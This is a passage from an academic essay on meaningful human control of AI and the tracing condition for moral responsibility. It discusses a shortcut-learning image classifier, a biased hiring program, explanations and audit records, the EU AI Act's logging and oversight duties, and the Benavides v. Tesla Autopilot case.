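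Some skills may also be too much to ask of most people. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners, who thought that monitoring an automated system should not be a key task for drivers. They said monitoring takes extensive training and personal characteristics that not everybody has. Some examiners doubted that drivers should be trained for such systems at all and preferred them to learn through experience, but it is then unclear who is responsible while a driver is still inexperienced. If the examiners are right about monitoring, ordinary drivers cannot meet the requirement for a car that needs constant watching, even with a good manual, so the manufacturer would have to change the car.

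### Being in a position to understand

The husky experiment shows why the opportunity to learn about a system would be a weak standard for being "in the position to understand" it. Before explaining any of the program's outputs, Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of them to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight of the answers were right. The program's two mistakes, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, were evidence that it was relying on snow. Only 12 students mentioned snow as something the program might be using, and 10 trusted it to work well in the real world. After the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the program. The sample is small, as the researchers acknowledge, but more than half of the students initially missed the cue despite having the evidence and relevant training.

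Whether we should blame someone for missing such a thing depends on why they missed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless it is his own fault, for example, if he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it or ignored a sign above the button. Holly Smith calls an act like this, which leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they later do, a "benighting act".

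Some philosophers, known as volitionists, argue that such ignorance is rarely blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out their reasoning, which applies equally to a pilot who starts to take off without knowing that the gust lock, which she should have released first, is still engaged:

1. The pilot is to blame for the take-off only if she is to blame for not knowing about the lock.
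2. People cannot choose their beliefs directly, so she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping a check.
3. She is to blame for skipping the check only if she was consciously aware that it was wrong, or if she was to blame for being unaware of it. In the latter case, the same question arises about a still earlier act.

The chain has to end with someone who acted against their own conscious judgement. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy think this seldom happens, and Gideon Rosen thinks we can seldom tell whether it has. If they are right, we should give up most of our ordinary judgements of blame.

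Many of their opponents reject this conclusion because they think a belief can count even when the person is not consciously thinking of it. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy, and if only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. Others hold that the capacity to become aware is enough. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes a further group, the attributionists, who hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern.

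The tracing condition accepts a person who is only in a position to understand the system, so it comes closest to the view that a capacity to understand is enough. Its defenders could make it more acceptable to volitionists by adding explicit duties. Suppose regulations require a commander to have a weapon tested in conditions like those she expects, and she knows this. If she skips the test, she probably knows that she should not, and even a volitionist could then blame her for what she failed to learn. Without such a rule, she may never have thought to have the weapon tested.

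International courts have had to decide how much ignorance to accept from commanders, although their rules concern crimes by subordinates, not machine failures. As Saxon explains, the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether a commander "had reason to know" of the crimes, for example by having sufficiently alarming information. The International Criminal Court asks whether a military commander "should have known". This imposes a more active duty to inquire, whether or not any information was available at the time, so negligently failing to find out is enough. The court holds civilian superiors responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

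Under these standards, a commander who leaves unread a report that an autonomous weapon fails in towns had reason to know about the failures. A commander who never asked for tests may have received no alarming information, so she might be better off under the tribunals' standard for having asked less. That is the wrong incentive if the aim is to have someone who understands the weapon. The "should have known" standard fits the tracing condition better, but it needs to allow for what people can realistically absorb. Saxon also warns that access to vast amounts of data does not guarantee that modern commanders know any particular fact.

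Another reason to distinguish understanding a system from being in a position to understand it is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people who can prevent harm. A commander who could have learned of a weapon's limits but did not will not stop a bad attack. Her failure to find out may justify blaming her afterwards, but preventing the harm requires somebody to actually understand the system before anyone uses it.

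### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Someone who knows about the snow still cannot predict which husky the program will misclassify next. Jeff the Jerk likewise could not foresee exactly what he would do, but Fischer and Tognazzini held him responsible because he could foresee the general kind of harm he would cause.

For machines, foreseeing a kind of failure should be enough if the description is specific enough to act on. If the villagers know that the program mistakes huskies in snow for wolves, they can refuse to use it or check every snowy picture themselves. Knowing only that it will make some mistakes is much less useful, since that is true of nearly every program. An error rate of 4% holds only where snow is as common behind each animal as it was in the original pictures, although it sounds more exact than either description.

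Someone who has only a vague idea of how a system might fail may still be responsible for not finding out more. Suppose the seller of the program knows that such programs often learn shortcuts, but not which one this program has learned. She can still test it on 20 of the village's huskies. On average, it would get 16 of them wrong, whereas the original score would lead her to expect fewer than one error. She would then know that the program fails there, even if she didn't know why. Her ignorance of the cue therefore excuses her only if she had no reasonable way to run such a test. How thorough the test should be depends on what is at stake, as in Timpe's example of the two jugglers. A program that triggers a gun would need far more testing than one that sorts holiday photographs.

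Tests are less informative if the system keeps learning afterwards, which was one of Matthias's main worries. Suppose the villagers correct the program's mistakes and it learns from the corrections. It might start relying on harnesses instead of snow, and then misjudge any husky that had slipped its harness. Somebody who had warned the village about snow would now have an outdated picture of the program. A person needs to know what such a system is learning from and how much it can change before its next test.

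Criminal law usually requires more than a vague awareness of risk. According to Saxon, the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda could convict someone who was aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would result from their conduct. At the International Criminal Court, a person who does not intend the crime must be aware that it *will* occur in the ordinary course of events, and recklessness is not enough. If a commander intentionally uses a weapon in a crowded city where it cannot comply with the laws of war, and civilians die, she is guilty of a war crime. If she acts reasonably in choosing the targets, the weapon and its programming, but the weapon attacks civilians anyway, Saxon concludes that she is not criminally culpable because she had no criminal intent.

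This second commander might understand the weapon as well as anyone could. The understanding requirement can therefore be fully met even when a court could not convict anyone. She could still be answerable for the attack, since she could explain why she thought it would be safe.

### Fitting the depth to the purpose

Ratti proposes that how much people need to understand depends on their discipline and what they are trying to do. The proposal concerns science, so Ratti adapts meaningful human control into "epistemic control" and leaves out moral awareness. The adapted tracing condition requires that at least one scientist can follow, by the standards of their field, how an instrument, method or project works. For instance, biologists who use the polymerase chain reaction can explain how it produced its result in terms that other biologists accept. The more fully scientists meet the conditions,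 the more control they have.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that machine learning pushes people away from the centre of science because networks represent the world in ways that people may be unable to interpret. Ratti replies that this matters only for some goals. In cancer genomics, researchers who want to explain a tumour must say which biological entities and processes are involved and how they are organised. The best models have too many features for anyone to turn them into such an explanation. But researchers who only want to sort tumours into molecular classes can check the model's classifications against clinical and laboratory measures without understanding how its parts relate. Ratti develops this argument for the tracking condition and says that an analogous one applies to how a network constructs its representations.

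People who want to classify rather than explain can do without knowing the mechanism, but they still need to know about shortcuts and where the classifications stop being reliable. The husky program and the network that relies on stray information in medical images are both classifiers. Checking a classifier against other measures will reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer in some of the cases checked. In the original collection of 1,000 pictures, even a perfect independent record of each animal's species would confirm that the husky program was right 96% of the time.

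Letting the purpose set the standard also has a danger, which Ratti's own work shows. Scientists who adopt machine learning tend to shift towards goals it serves well, such as prediction, and away from others, such as explanation. If the required understanding depends on the goal, and the tool influences the goal, people may end up requiring only as much understanding as the tool allows. That may be acceptable in biology, but it is harder to accept when the system affects other people, because they have purposes of their own. An employer may only want software that predicts who will do a job well, but a rejected applicant like April wants to know why she was turned down.

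These problems relate to a broader complaint that a requirement to understand a system is empty if it doesn't specify how deep the understanding must be. Kozlovski says the framework is intentionally vague on this point so that people can adapt it to different settings. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise say their theory does not cover what degree of control makes someone a suitable target for moral responsibility. A company could exploit this vagueness by declaring that whatever its staff happen to know is enough.

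The reply that the requirement must fit each setting has some merit, since the level of understanding suited to a surgical robot would be excessive for a smart home. The law also uses open standards. Saxon notes that judges have decided whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances could have expected. That standard has substance, but judges apply it, not the person who ordered the attack.

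The requirement can avoid the complaint if it sets a minimum for every system. Someone should know the conditions under which the system fails in ways that matter for its intended use, and be able to tell whether those conditions are present. They could learn the conditions by identifying the cues the system relies on or by testing it in the relevant setting. The buyer who knows only the score does not meet this minimum, whether the program guards a village or sorts photographs. Above the minimum, how much someone must understand can depend on the stakes and on what affected people are entitled to know.

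Someone other than the system's seller or deployer also has to decide how much more is needed. Ratti can leave this decision to the disciplines because biologists already share standards for judging each other's methods. New consumer products may have no community with shared standards. The Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in the cars they buy.

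## What explanations and records contribute

Engineers can support the tracing condition with explanations and records. People can use an explanation to understand why a system produced a particular output, ideally before they act on it. Investigators can use records to reconstruct how people built a system and what it did. Engineers and regulators call this traceability, but "technical traceability" is a clearer name, because a system can have excellent records even if nobody who built or used it met the tracing condition.

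### Herbert and the hiring program

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use the case of Herbert, the personnel manager who turned down April, to show how a computer program can leave nobody responsible for discrimination. In their version, April is a Black woman, and Herbert rejects her because a hiring program recommends it. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see how it arrives at its recommendations. He has good reason to trust it because it is accredited.

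Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert is not accountable for discriminating against April. They hold that a person is responsible for doing something only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it. John at the fitness centre, for example, knew that he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. No earlier fault makes him responsible either, because he was justified in trusting the program and so is not to blame for his ignorance.

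Their argument covers only accountability, but Kozlovski thinks the other two senses of responsibility do not apply either. Herbert is not answerable for the discrimination, because he can explain why he followed the program's recommendation but not why the program made it. The discrimination is also not attributable to him, because the rejection did not express any value he holds, and it would be unfair to call him a racist for it.

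This may excuse Herbert too easily, because he can answer for relying on the program even if he cannot answer for its bias. April can reasonably ask him what the accreditation covered and whether he ever compared the program's recommendations for different groups of applicants. If he has no idea, we may start to doubt that he was justified in trusting the program.

April might blame the program's developers instead, but Baum and colleagues expect this to fail in many cases. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who is responsible, and perhaps none of them is. Developers may have been unable to foresee the bias, because their data often omits characteristics such as sexual orientation, and good overall statistics can hide a disadvantage for one group. They might even have built the least biased program possible, which still treats a few applicants unfairly.

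Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make each important decision, with the program only giving advice. They offer two reasons for ensuring that someone can be responsible. The first is that a manager who expects blame for a bad decision will take more care over it. The second is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but many people helped to build and use the program that harmed April, so it seems that April should be able to blame someone.

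The second reason needs care, because April's wish to blame someone does not make anyone blameworthy. Putting Herbert in the loop so that she has somebody to blame could make him the kind of scapegoat called a "moral crumple zone". Baum and colleagues avoid this by requiring that he also have an explanation.

If the program counted April's race and gender against her, an explanation could tell Herbert so, and he could then know that following the advice would be discrimination. More often, a program learns to use innocent-looking substitutes, such as her college, her hobbies and her zip code. Herbert might recognise the college as a historically Black one, become suspicious and check how the program rates similar applicants. Baum and colleagues suggest that if he knows too little about such bias to become suspicious, whoever should have prepared him for the job may be indirectly responsible.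 The explanation removes Herbert's excuse, so he must either investigate or accept blame for going ahead.

### When Herbert disagrees

Baum and colleagues add a harder version of the case. Herbert reads the ten best applications and places April among the top three, but the program does not. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. Herbert's reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive, so he wonders whether the program's ranking reflects something he missed.

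Perhaps people with April's combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs, in which case her strengths would be a reason not to hire her. Or perhaps the program has a bug or is biased against women of colour. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which is true, so either choice is arbitrary. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether rejecting April would help.

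Even if such disagreements are rare, Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert needs to know the program's reasons if he listens to it when it disagrees with him. If he listens only when it agrees, they say, it adds nothing to his decisions. This second claim is too strong, since a second opinion that agrees with us can still justify more confidence. They concede that a known track record could help Herbert decide whom to trust, though it is often hard to establish one in hiring because a company rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

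Doctors express a similar need. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary programs that give medical advice. Those who compared such a program with a colleague all said they had to understand the reasoning behind a suggestion before accepting it. One physician said that a colleague can defend a suggestion and respond to objections, whereas with the program "it ends with a suggestion". Another pointed out that patients benefit when a physician uses the treatment he or she knows best, but the program might recommend a different one. An explanation would show that the program had not taken the physician's experience into account.

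These interviews show what physicians want, but they do not show whether explanations improve physicians' decisions. Physicians also have limited attention for explanations. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues cite earlier findings that clinicians ignore between 49% and 96% of the medication alerts that interrupt their work. If Herbert dismisses explanations at a similar rate, he will be in a position to know about the bias but will not prevent it.

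### Whether tracing requires explanations

Baum and colleagues recommend explanations that give a program's reasons, because people already use reasons to settle disagreements. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are considerations that lead someone to act, whether or not they are true. For example, if someone eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron, its supposed iron content is a motivating reason but not a normative one.

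An explanation of a program's advice should give the program's motivating reasons, since these can reveal its mistakes. Baum and colleagues use "reasons" to mean only the information that led to the program's output, so they need not assume that it thinks. The explanation need not list everything the program used, just as people explaining their actions usually mention only the few considerations that matter most.

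Santoni de Sio is more doubtful about explainability. In his 2024 book *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, as quoted by Kozlovski, he calls it "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps. He sees it as one useful element in a larger strategy, and says that relying on it too heavily risks treating a social problem as purely technical.

Explanations alone are not sufficient. Herbert might receive a perfect explanation but have no authority to overrule the program, or have 200 applications to process in one morning. He might also think that fairness is the software company's responsibility, in which case he would not meet the moral awareness requirement.

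Whether explanations are necessary depends on what we want someone to be responsible for. Testing can provide the understanding that the tracing condition requires without an explanation of any single answer, as it could for the husky program. Baum and colleagues accept that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car in an emergency, leave no time for a human to read an explanation. They think it may be right to use such cars even if this leaves a responsibility gap, provided the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

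But a general understanding of the program is not enough to answer April. Suppose an engineer knows that the program treats about one applicant in fifty unfairly, and takes responsibility for that. The system may then meet the tracing condition, but the engineer cannot tell April whether she is one of those applicants. To answer for a particular decision, someone needs to know why the program recommended it. So Santoni de Sio is right about the tracing condition as he and van den Hoven define it, and Baum and colleagues are right about what April is owed.

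In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) similarly distinguishes between systems and decisions. We do not expect people to explain every decision they can make, only those that call for an explanation, such as refusing a loan. Robbins thinks we should treat artificial intelligence the same way and not use opaque machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation.

He also argues that explanations defeat the purpose of machine learning, because they help us only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and in that case we can write them into an ordinary program. This objection seems too strong. Herbert can recognise that a zip code is a bad reason to reject a manager without being able to list every good reason for hiring one. An explanation can therefore help him catch some unacceptable considerations, even if nobody could list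 all the acceptable ones.

### Reasons that leave the choice open

Even a complete and accurate list of reasons may not show why a system chose one option over another. Kozlovski argues that reasons often leave several options open. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should decide the choice, and it usually would not.

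In Kozlovski's main example, a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, although there were reasonable grounds for either choice. The doctor who follows the advice has to answer for the decision. If she says only that the system took A's age into account, she has not explained why age outweighed everything in B's favour.

An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose the system gives each patient two scores out of ten, one for the years of life they would gain and one for how long they have waited. Patient A scores 8 and 4, and patient B scores 5 and 8. If w is the weight on years gained and 1 − w is the weight on waiting time, A's total is 8w + 4(1 − w) and B's is 5w + 8(1 − w). A comes first only if w is greater than 4/7, about 0.57.

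| Weight on years gained | Patient A | Patient B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |

If the weight is 0.6, the explanation "The system chose A because A would gain more years" is true. But A would gain more years at any weight, so the explanation does not show why A came first. The doctor would also need to know the weight, who chose it and why they did not choose 0.5. Kozlovski doubts that such exact weights always correspond to anything real, because a year of life and a year of waiting have no common unit.

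The three senses of responsibility require different levels of explanation. Kozlovski thinks a simple explanation may be enough for accountability, because the main concern is to rule out clearly bad reasons, such as a patient's ethnicity. Answerability requires more, since the doctor has to justify the trade-off. Attributability is harder still to achieve, because if she approves a recommendation without knowing which value judgements produced it, the decision does not express her own values. She may also be less inclined to contest the recommendation, because the reasons for it look acceptable.

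One proposal is that such systems make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice. Kozlovski replies that this would severely limit a system's usefulness if such cases are common. If the system does make a recommendation in these cases, its designers must tell the doctor about the trade-offs they have built in.

His argument does not show that tracing is impossible in these cases. Doctors without computers also have to choose between two deserving patients, and we still expect them to answer for their decisions. A doctor can say that both choices were reasonable and that she gave more weight to years gained. When a system makes the recommendation, somebody has usually made that judgement in advance by setting the weight or choosing the examples the system learned it from. If that person knew what they were deciding, they can answer for the trade-off better than the doctor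 can. But if the weight emerged from training and nobody examined it, there is a real gap in tracing.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation can also be false. Engineers can build a program simple enough for people to follow directly, but Kozlovski notes that this takes a lot of expertise and computing resources. If they instead build a second program to explain the first, its explanation may be only a plausible story. A language model can also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Kozlovski quotes a 2025 paper by Fazl Barez and colleagues, which warns that these steps can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and that this gap "is not a rare anomaly".

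One way to check an explanation is to change a single detail of the input. Suppose Herbert submits April's application twice, the second time with a different college of the same standing. Her ranking rises from eighth to second, but both of the program's explanations mention only her work experience. The college affected her ranking, so the explanations left out part of the cause. An explanation that passes this test for colleges might still omit the effect of zip codes.

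A false explanation can be worse for April than none. Without an explanation, Herbert at least knows that he does not know why the program ranked her low. A false explanation that she lacks experience gives him one more reason to trust a biased recommendation and a better excuse afterwards. Baum and colleagues foresee this danger and require an explanation to give the information that actually contributed to the output, so their argument supports only accurate explanations. Herbert cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate just by reading it. To check, he or an investigator must be able to run the program again on the same application, which is possible only if the company has kept the right records.

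### What records have to cover

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) argues that technical traceability requires records that show how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll compares how AI principles and policy documents from around the world describe traceability, derives software requirements from them and matches these with available tools. He finds that the tools fall short of some of these requirements.

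Other work specifies which stages records should cover. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposes audit trails that run from when an institution defines the problem it wants to solve, through training and development, to the analysis of accidents. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds records of how users behave when working with the system. In April's case, a full set of records might answer the following questions.

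| Records of | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the company bought the program to do, and whether this included choosing managers |
| Design | Which parts of an application the program uses, and who approved them |
| Data | Whose applications and careers the program learned from |
| Testing | Whether anyone compared its advice about Black women with its advice about other applicants |
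| Operation | Which version ranked April, what information it used, what it recommended and what Herbert did |

An investigator could use the operational records to repeat the test with a different college. If the company had replaced the program and deleted the old version, the test would show only how the new version treats April. The other records help explain a result once somebody has found it. For example, if the program learned from past hiring decisions and most successful applicants had come from a few colleges, the data records might show why it marked April down.

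*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines traceability as the ability to link outcomes back to design choices, data use and responsible parties. It treats records as only one part of accountability, which also requires identifiable people or organisations, some way of questioning them, and possible consequences. Complete records of the hiring program would do little to help April if no court, regulator or internal panel could demand them.

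Many organisations already keep records, but these may be hard to bring together. In a survey for *Accountability Capture* (2025), in-house staff had helped to design the algorithmic system in 65% of responses, contractors or consultants in 41%, and organisations hired to build a custom system in 32%. The figures overlap because several parties often work on one system. Many records also remain in manual formats. An investigator might therefore find Herbert's decision in a personnel file and the program's test results at another company.

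Detailed records also carry risks. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an adversary who gains access to audit tools might learn how an algorithm works and use that knowledge to attack it. The records that help an investigator find a weakness in a weapon could also help an enemy exploit it.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that cybersecurity rules and standards for cars already require end-to-end traceability of vehicle software. It finds no equivalent for AI agents in power systems, robotics or communication networks, and recommends that these agents have a single chain of records from a user's request through human approval to the final action.

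### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is phasing in the duties over several years. The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. These include programs that help select job applicants, so the duties would cover a program like Herbert's.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act's preamble connects these logs to a wider need for information about how a system was developed and how it performs. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the technical documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, how its makers trained and tested it, and how they manage its risks. The makers should also keep the documentation up to date. According to *From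 Principles to Practice* (2024), the logs are meant to let people trace and verify a system's activities.

These duties cover most of the table above, but they do not guarantee that anyone will discover the bias against April. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the logs let regulators verify whether a system operated as intended and within the applicable rules. A biased hiring program may seem to work as its makers intended, ranking applicants promptly and without errors. Its log would contain evidence of discrimination, but only someone who compared many applications would see it.

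Article 14 is closer to the tracing condition because it concerns people. Providers must design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These abilities resemble the understanding requirement, but the Act adds the power to intervene, which the 2018 definition omits.

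Article 14 requires less in another respect, because it contains nothing like the moral awareness requirement. Herbert could pass a course on the program's limitations and still believe that any discrimination would be the supplier's fault.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. An investigator would then have a name, which might satisfy the weaker version of the tracing condition. To satisfy the stronger version, the investigator would also have to find out whether the named person could judge a match or had just approved whatever appeared on the screen.

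### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A fatal crash in Florida shows that records can matter a great deal and still leave much undecided. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked SUV. Of the two people standing beside it, Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo survived.

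Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla, which told them that it did not have key data about the crash. Their lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that he found the data on a chip from the car. They add, in a passage reproduced by FlowingData (2025), that the data was marked for deletion and that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision within moments of the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyers called the failure to produce the data a mistake and argued that the evidence about it was prejudicial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

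The car had therefore recorded the crash, but the defendant controlled the record. A duty to keep logs does little to help injured people if they need a hacker to obtain the logs.

Such data can show how fast a car was travelling, whether its assistance system was on and what the driver did with the controls. It can disprove a driver's false claim to have braked, or a company's false claim that its system was off. But the main arguments about Tesla's responsibility concerned the design of the car. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the two main theories of what was wrong with it were that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and that Tesla had not done enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. The plaintiffs also criticised the name "Autopilot" as misleading about what the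 system could do.

Crash data can support part of this case by showing where the car was and whether Autopilot was on, but it cannot show that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot there. To decide that, a jury needs evidence about other possible designs and a standard for judging the one Tesla chose. The data also cannot show what McGee believed about Autopilot, which matters if its name misled him.

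In the Benavides case, Tesla blamed the driver. The same defense had succeeded in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the Benavides victims were not in the Tesla, and the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence at trial "more than supported" it.

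The case then went to a federal appeals court. In September 2026, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, rather than any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Both sides can accept the same facts about the speed, the road and the dropped phone. They disagree about which earlier choices make someone responsible for the deaths and injuries that follow, and a more detailed log would not settle that.

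### From a cause to a person

The jury assigned a share of responsibility to Tesla as a company. A court can order a company to pay damages even if its knowledge was scattered among employees and none of them understood the whole danger, but the tracing condition requires a particular person with that understanding.

Cars from two companies could crash in the same way and leave identical logs, with the same cause and the same kind of signature, even though only the first company meets the tracing condition. Suppose a safety engineer at the first company knew that drivers tend to look away when the assistance system is on. She signed the form approving its use on roads with intersections, knowing that people could rightly blame her if someone died. At the second company, the software and safety teams each assumed that the other had studied how drivers behave, and an engineer signed the same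 form without reading the test results.

A system can also meet the tracing condition without records, because records are evidence that the condition is met and not part of it. Someone who builds a simple robot for her own workshop may understand it thoroughly and accept responsibility for it without keeping a log. If the robot injures a visitor, investigators may struggle to prove what she knew, but the system would still have met the condition.

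Some technical standards seem to require more than this. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) collects several definitions of traceability. One defines it as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". Another concerns tracing an action to the person or organisation on whose behalf a system performs it. The paper objects that the record itself contains no assessment of whether these requirements have been met. A design file might accurately record that Autopilot works on roads with intersections because customers want it to, but somebody still has to decide whether that reason was good enough.

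Better records could at least make it easier to check whether a person understands a system. A signature records that they approved it but not what they expected it to do, which a written prediction would show. Before Herbert's company starts using the hiring program, it could ask him which kinds of applicant the program is likely to misjudge, and then test the program on such applicants. If he predicts its failures reasonably well, the company has some evidence that he understands it. If he does not, the company can still train him or choose another program before this one ranks anyone.

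## Knowing that one will be held responsible

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added the moral awareness requirement because someone like Herbert may understand a system's mistakes and still regard them as the supplier's problem. They cite earlier arguments that people who increasingly rely on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, pessimists fear that the more soldiers can blame a machine when things go wrong, the less care they will take to prevent it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* cites psychological evidence that people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm.

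Sympathy, as well as responsibility, motivates people to prevent harm. A passer-by who sees a robot rolling towards a child will shout, even if they aren't responsible for the robot. But much of the work that makes autonomous systems safe is tedious, such as reading test results for conditions that may never occur, and the people at risk are usually strangers. Sympathy is a weaker motive for doing this work, so it helps if someone expects to be held responsible for skipping it.

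### What the person has to be aware of

Suppose a lieutenant on a warship is about to switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Standing orders make the officer who switches it on responsible for what it hits. If she has never read the orders, she could know this but doesn't. If she has read them and sees that passengers' families could rightly blame her if the system hit an airliner, she knows that she is responsible, even if she seldom thinks about it. She accepts the responsibility if she also acts on it, for instance by checking for scheduled flights before switching the system on.

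The definition requires only that she be in a position to know. Elsewhere in the paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect more, writing that commanders should "realize that they are responsible". In their example of a responsibility gap, the programmers "do not feel responsible" for how others use the weapon. But those programmers could perhaps have found out that they were responsible by asking, in which case they would satisfy the definition.

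The definition also requires that the reactions be legitimate. An operator who expects her superiors to scapegoat her foresees their reactions but does not regard them as fair. Reactions are legitimate only if something already justifies them, such as her role or an earlier decision, so being aware of them cannot by itself make her responsible.

Knowing that one is responsible also differs from feeling in control. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people who used an AI system to reply to emails by answering its questions reported a much weaker sense of agency than when they wrote without AI (r = 0.88). They presumably still knew they would be held responsible for whatever they sent.

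### Experiments on agency and responsibility

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists can ask people about it afterwards or measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers take an underestimated interval as a sign that the person felt in control.

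*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes how Berberian and colleagues used this measure in a flight simulator. Participants watched a flight plan until another plane caused a conflict. They then chose a command, entered it with a button, and estimated the time between the press and a sound giving feedback on the result. The researchers varied how much of the task the computer performed. The sense of agency fell as automation increased, according to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*.

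Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied people who give an instruction that a computer then carries out. In the second of two online experiments, they analysed data from 47 people who played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, a synthetic voice announced the direction before the ghost moved.

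After the researchers adjusted for the true length of the intervals, players underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, or 0.4 standard deviations. They did not underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no significant difference to these estimates. But when the researchers asked players whether they had caused the movement, those who had chosen a direction and won points mostly said yes, while those who had only pressed the space bar mostly said no. In the first experiment, with 35 people and a moving square, binding also occurred for the immediate effect of the key press but not for the final movement.

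Players never moved the ghost without the computer, so the experiment cannot show that the computer lowered their sense of agency. The second interval also began with the computer's voice, not with an action by the player. The space-bar rounds are still instructive because, as when launching an autonomous system, a person starts a process that then selects the action. People in that position may sincerely judge that they did not cause the result, although a random choice worth ten points is very different from using a weapon.

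In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and in some blocks an AI system recommended a choice first. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt for the decision on a scale from −100 to 100.

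| Condition | Average rating | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.22 | .25 |
| With AI | 69.11 | |
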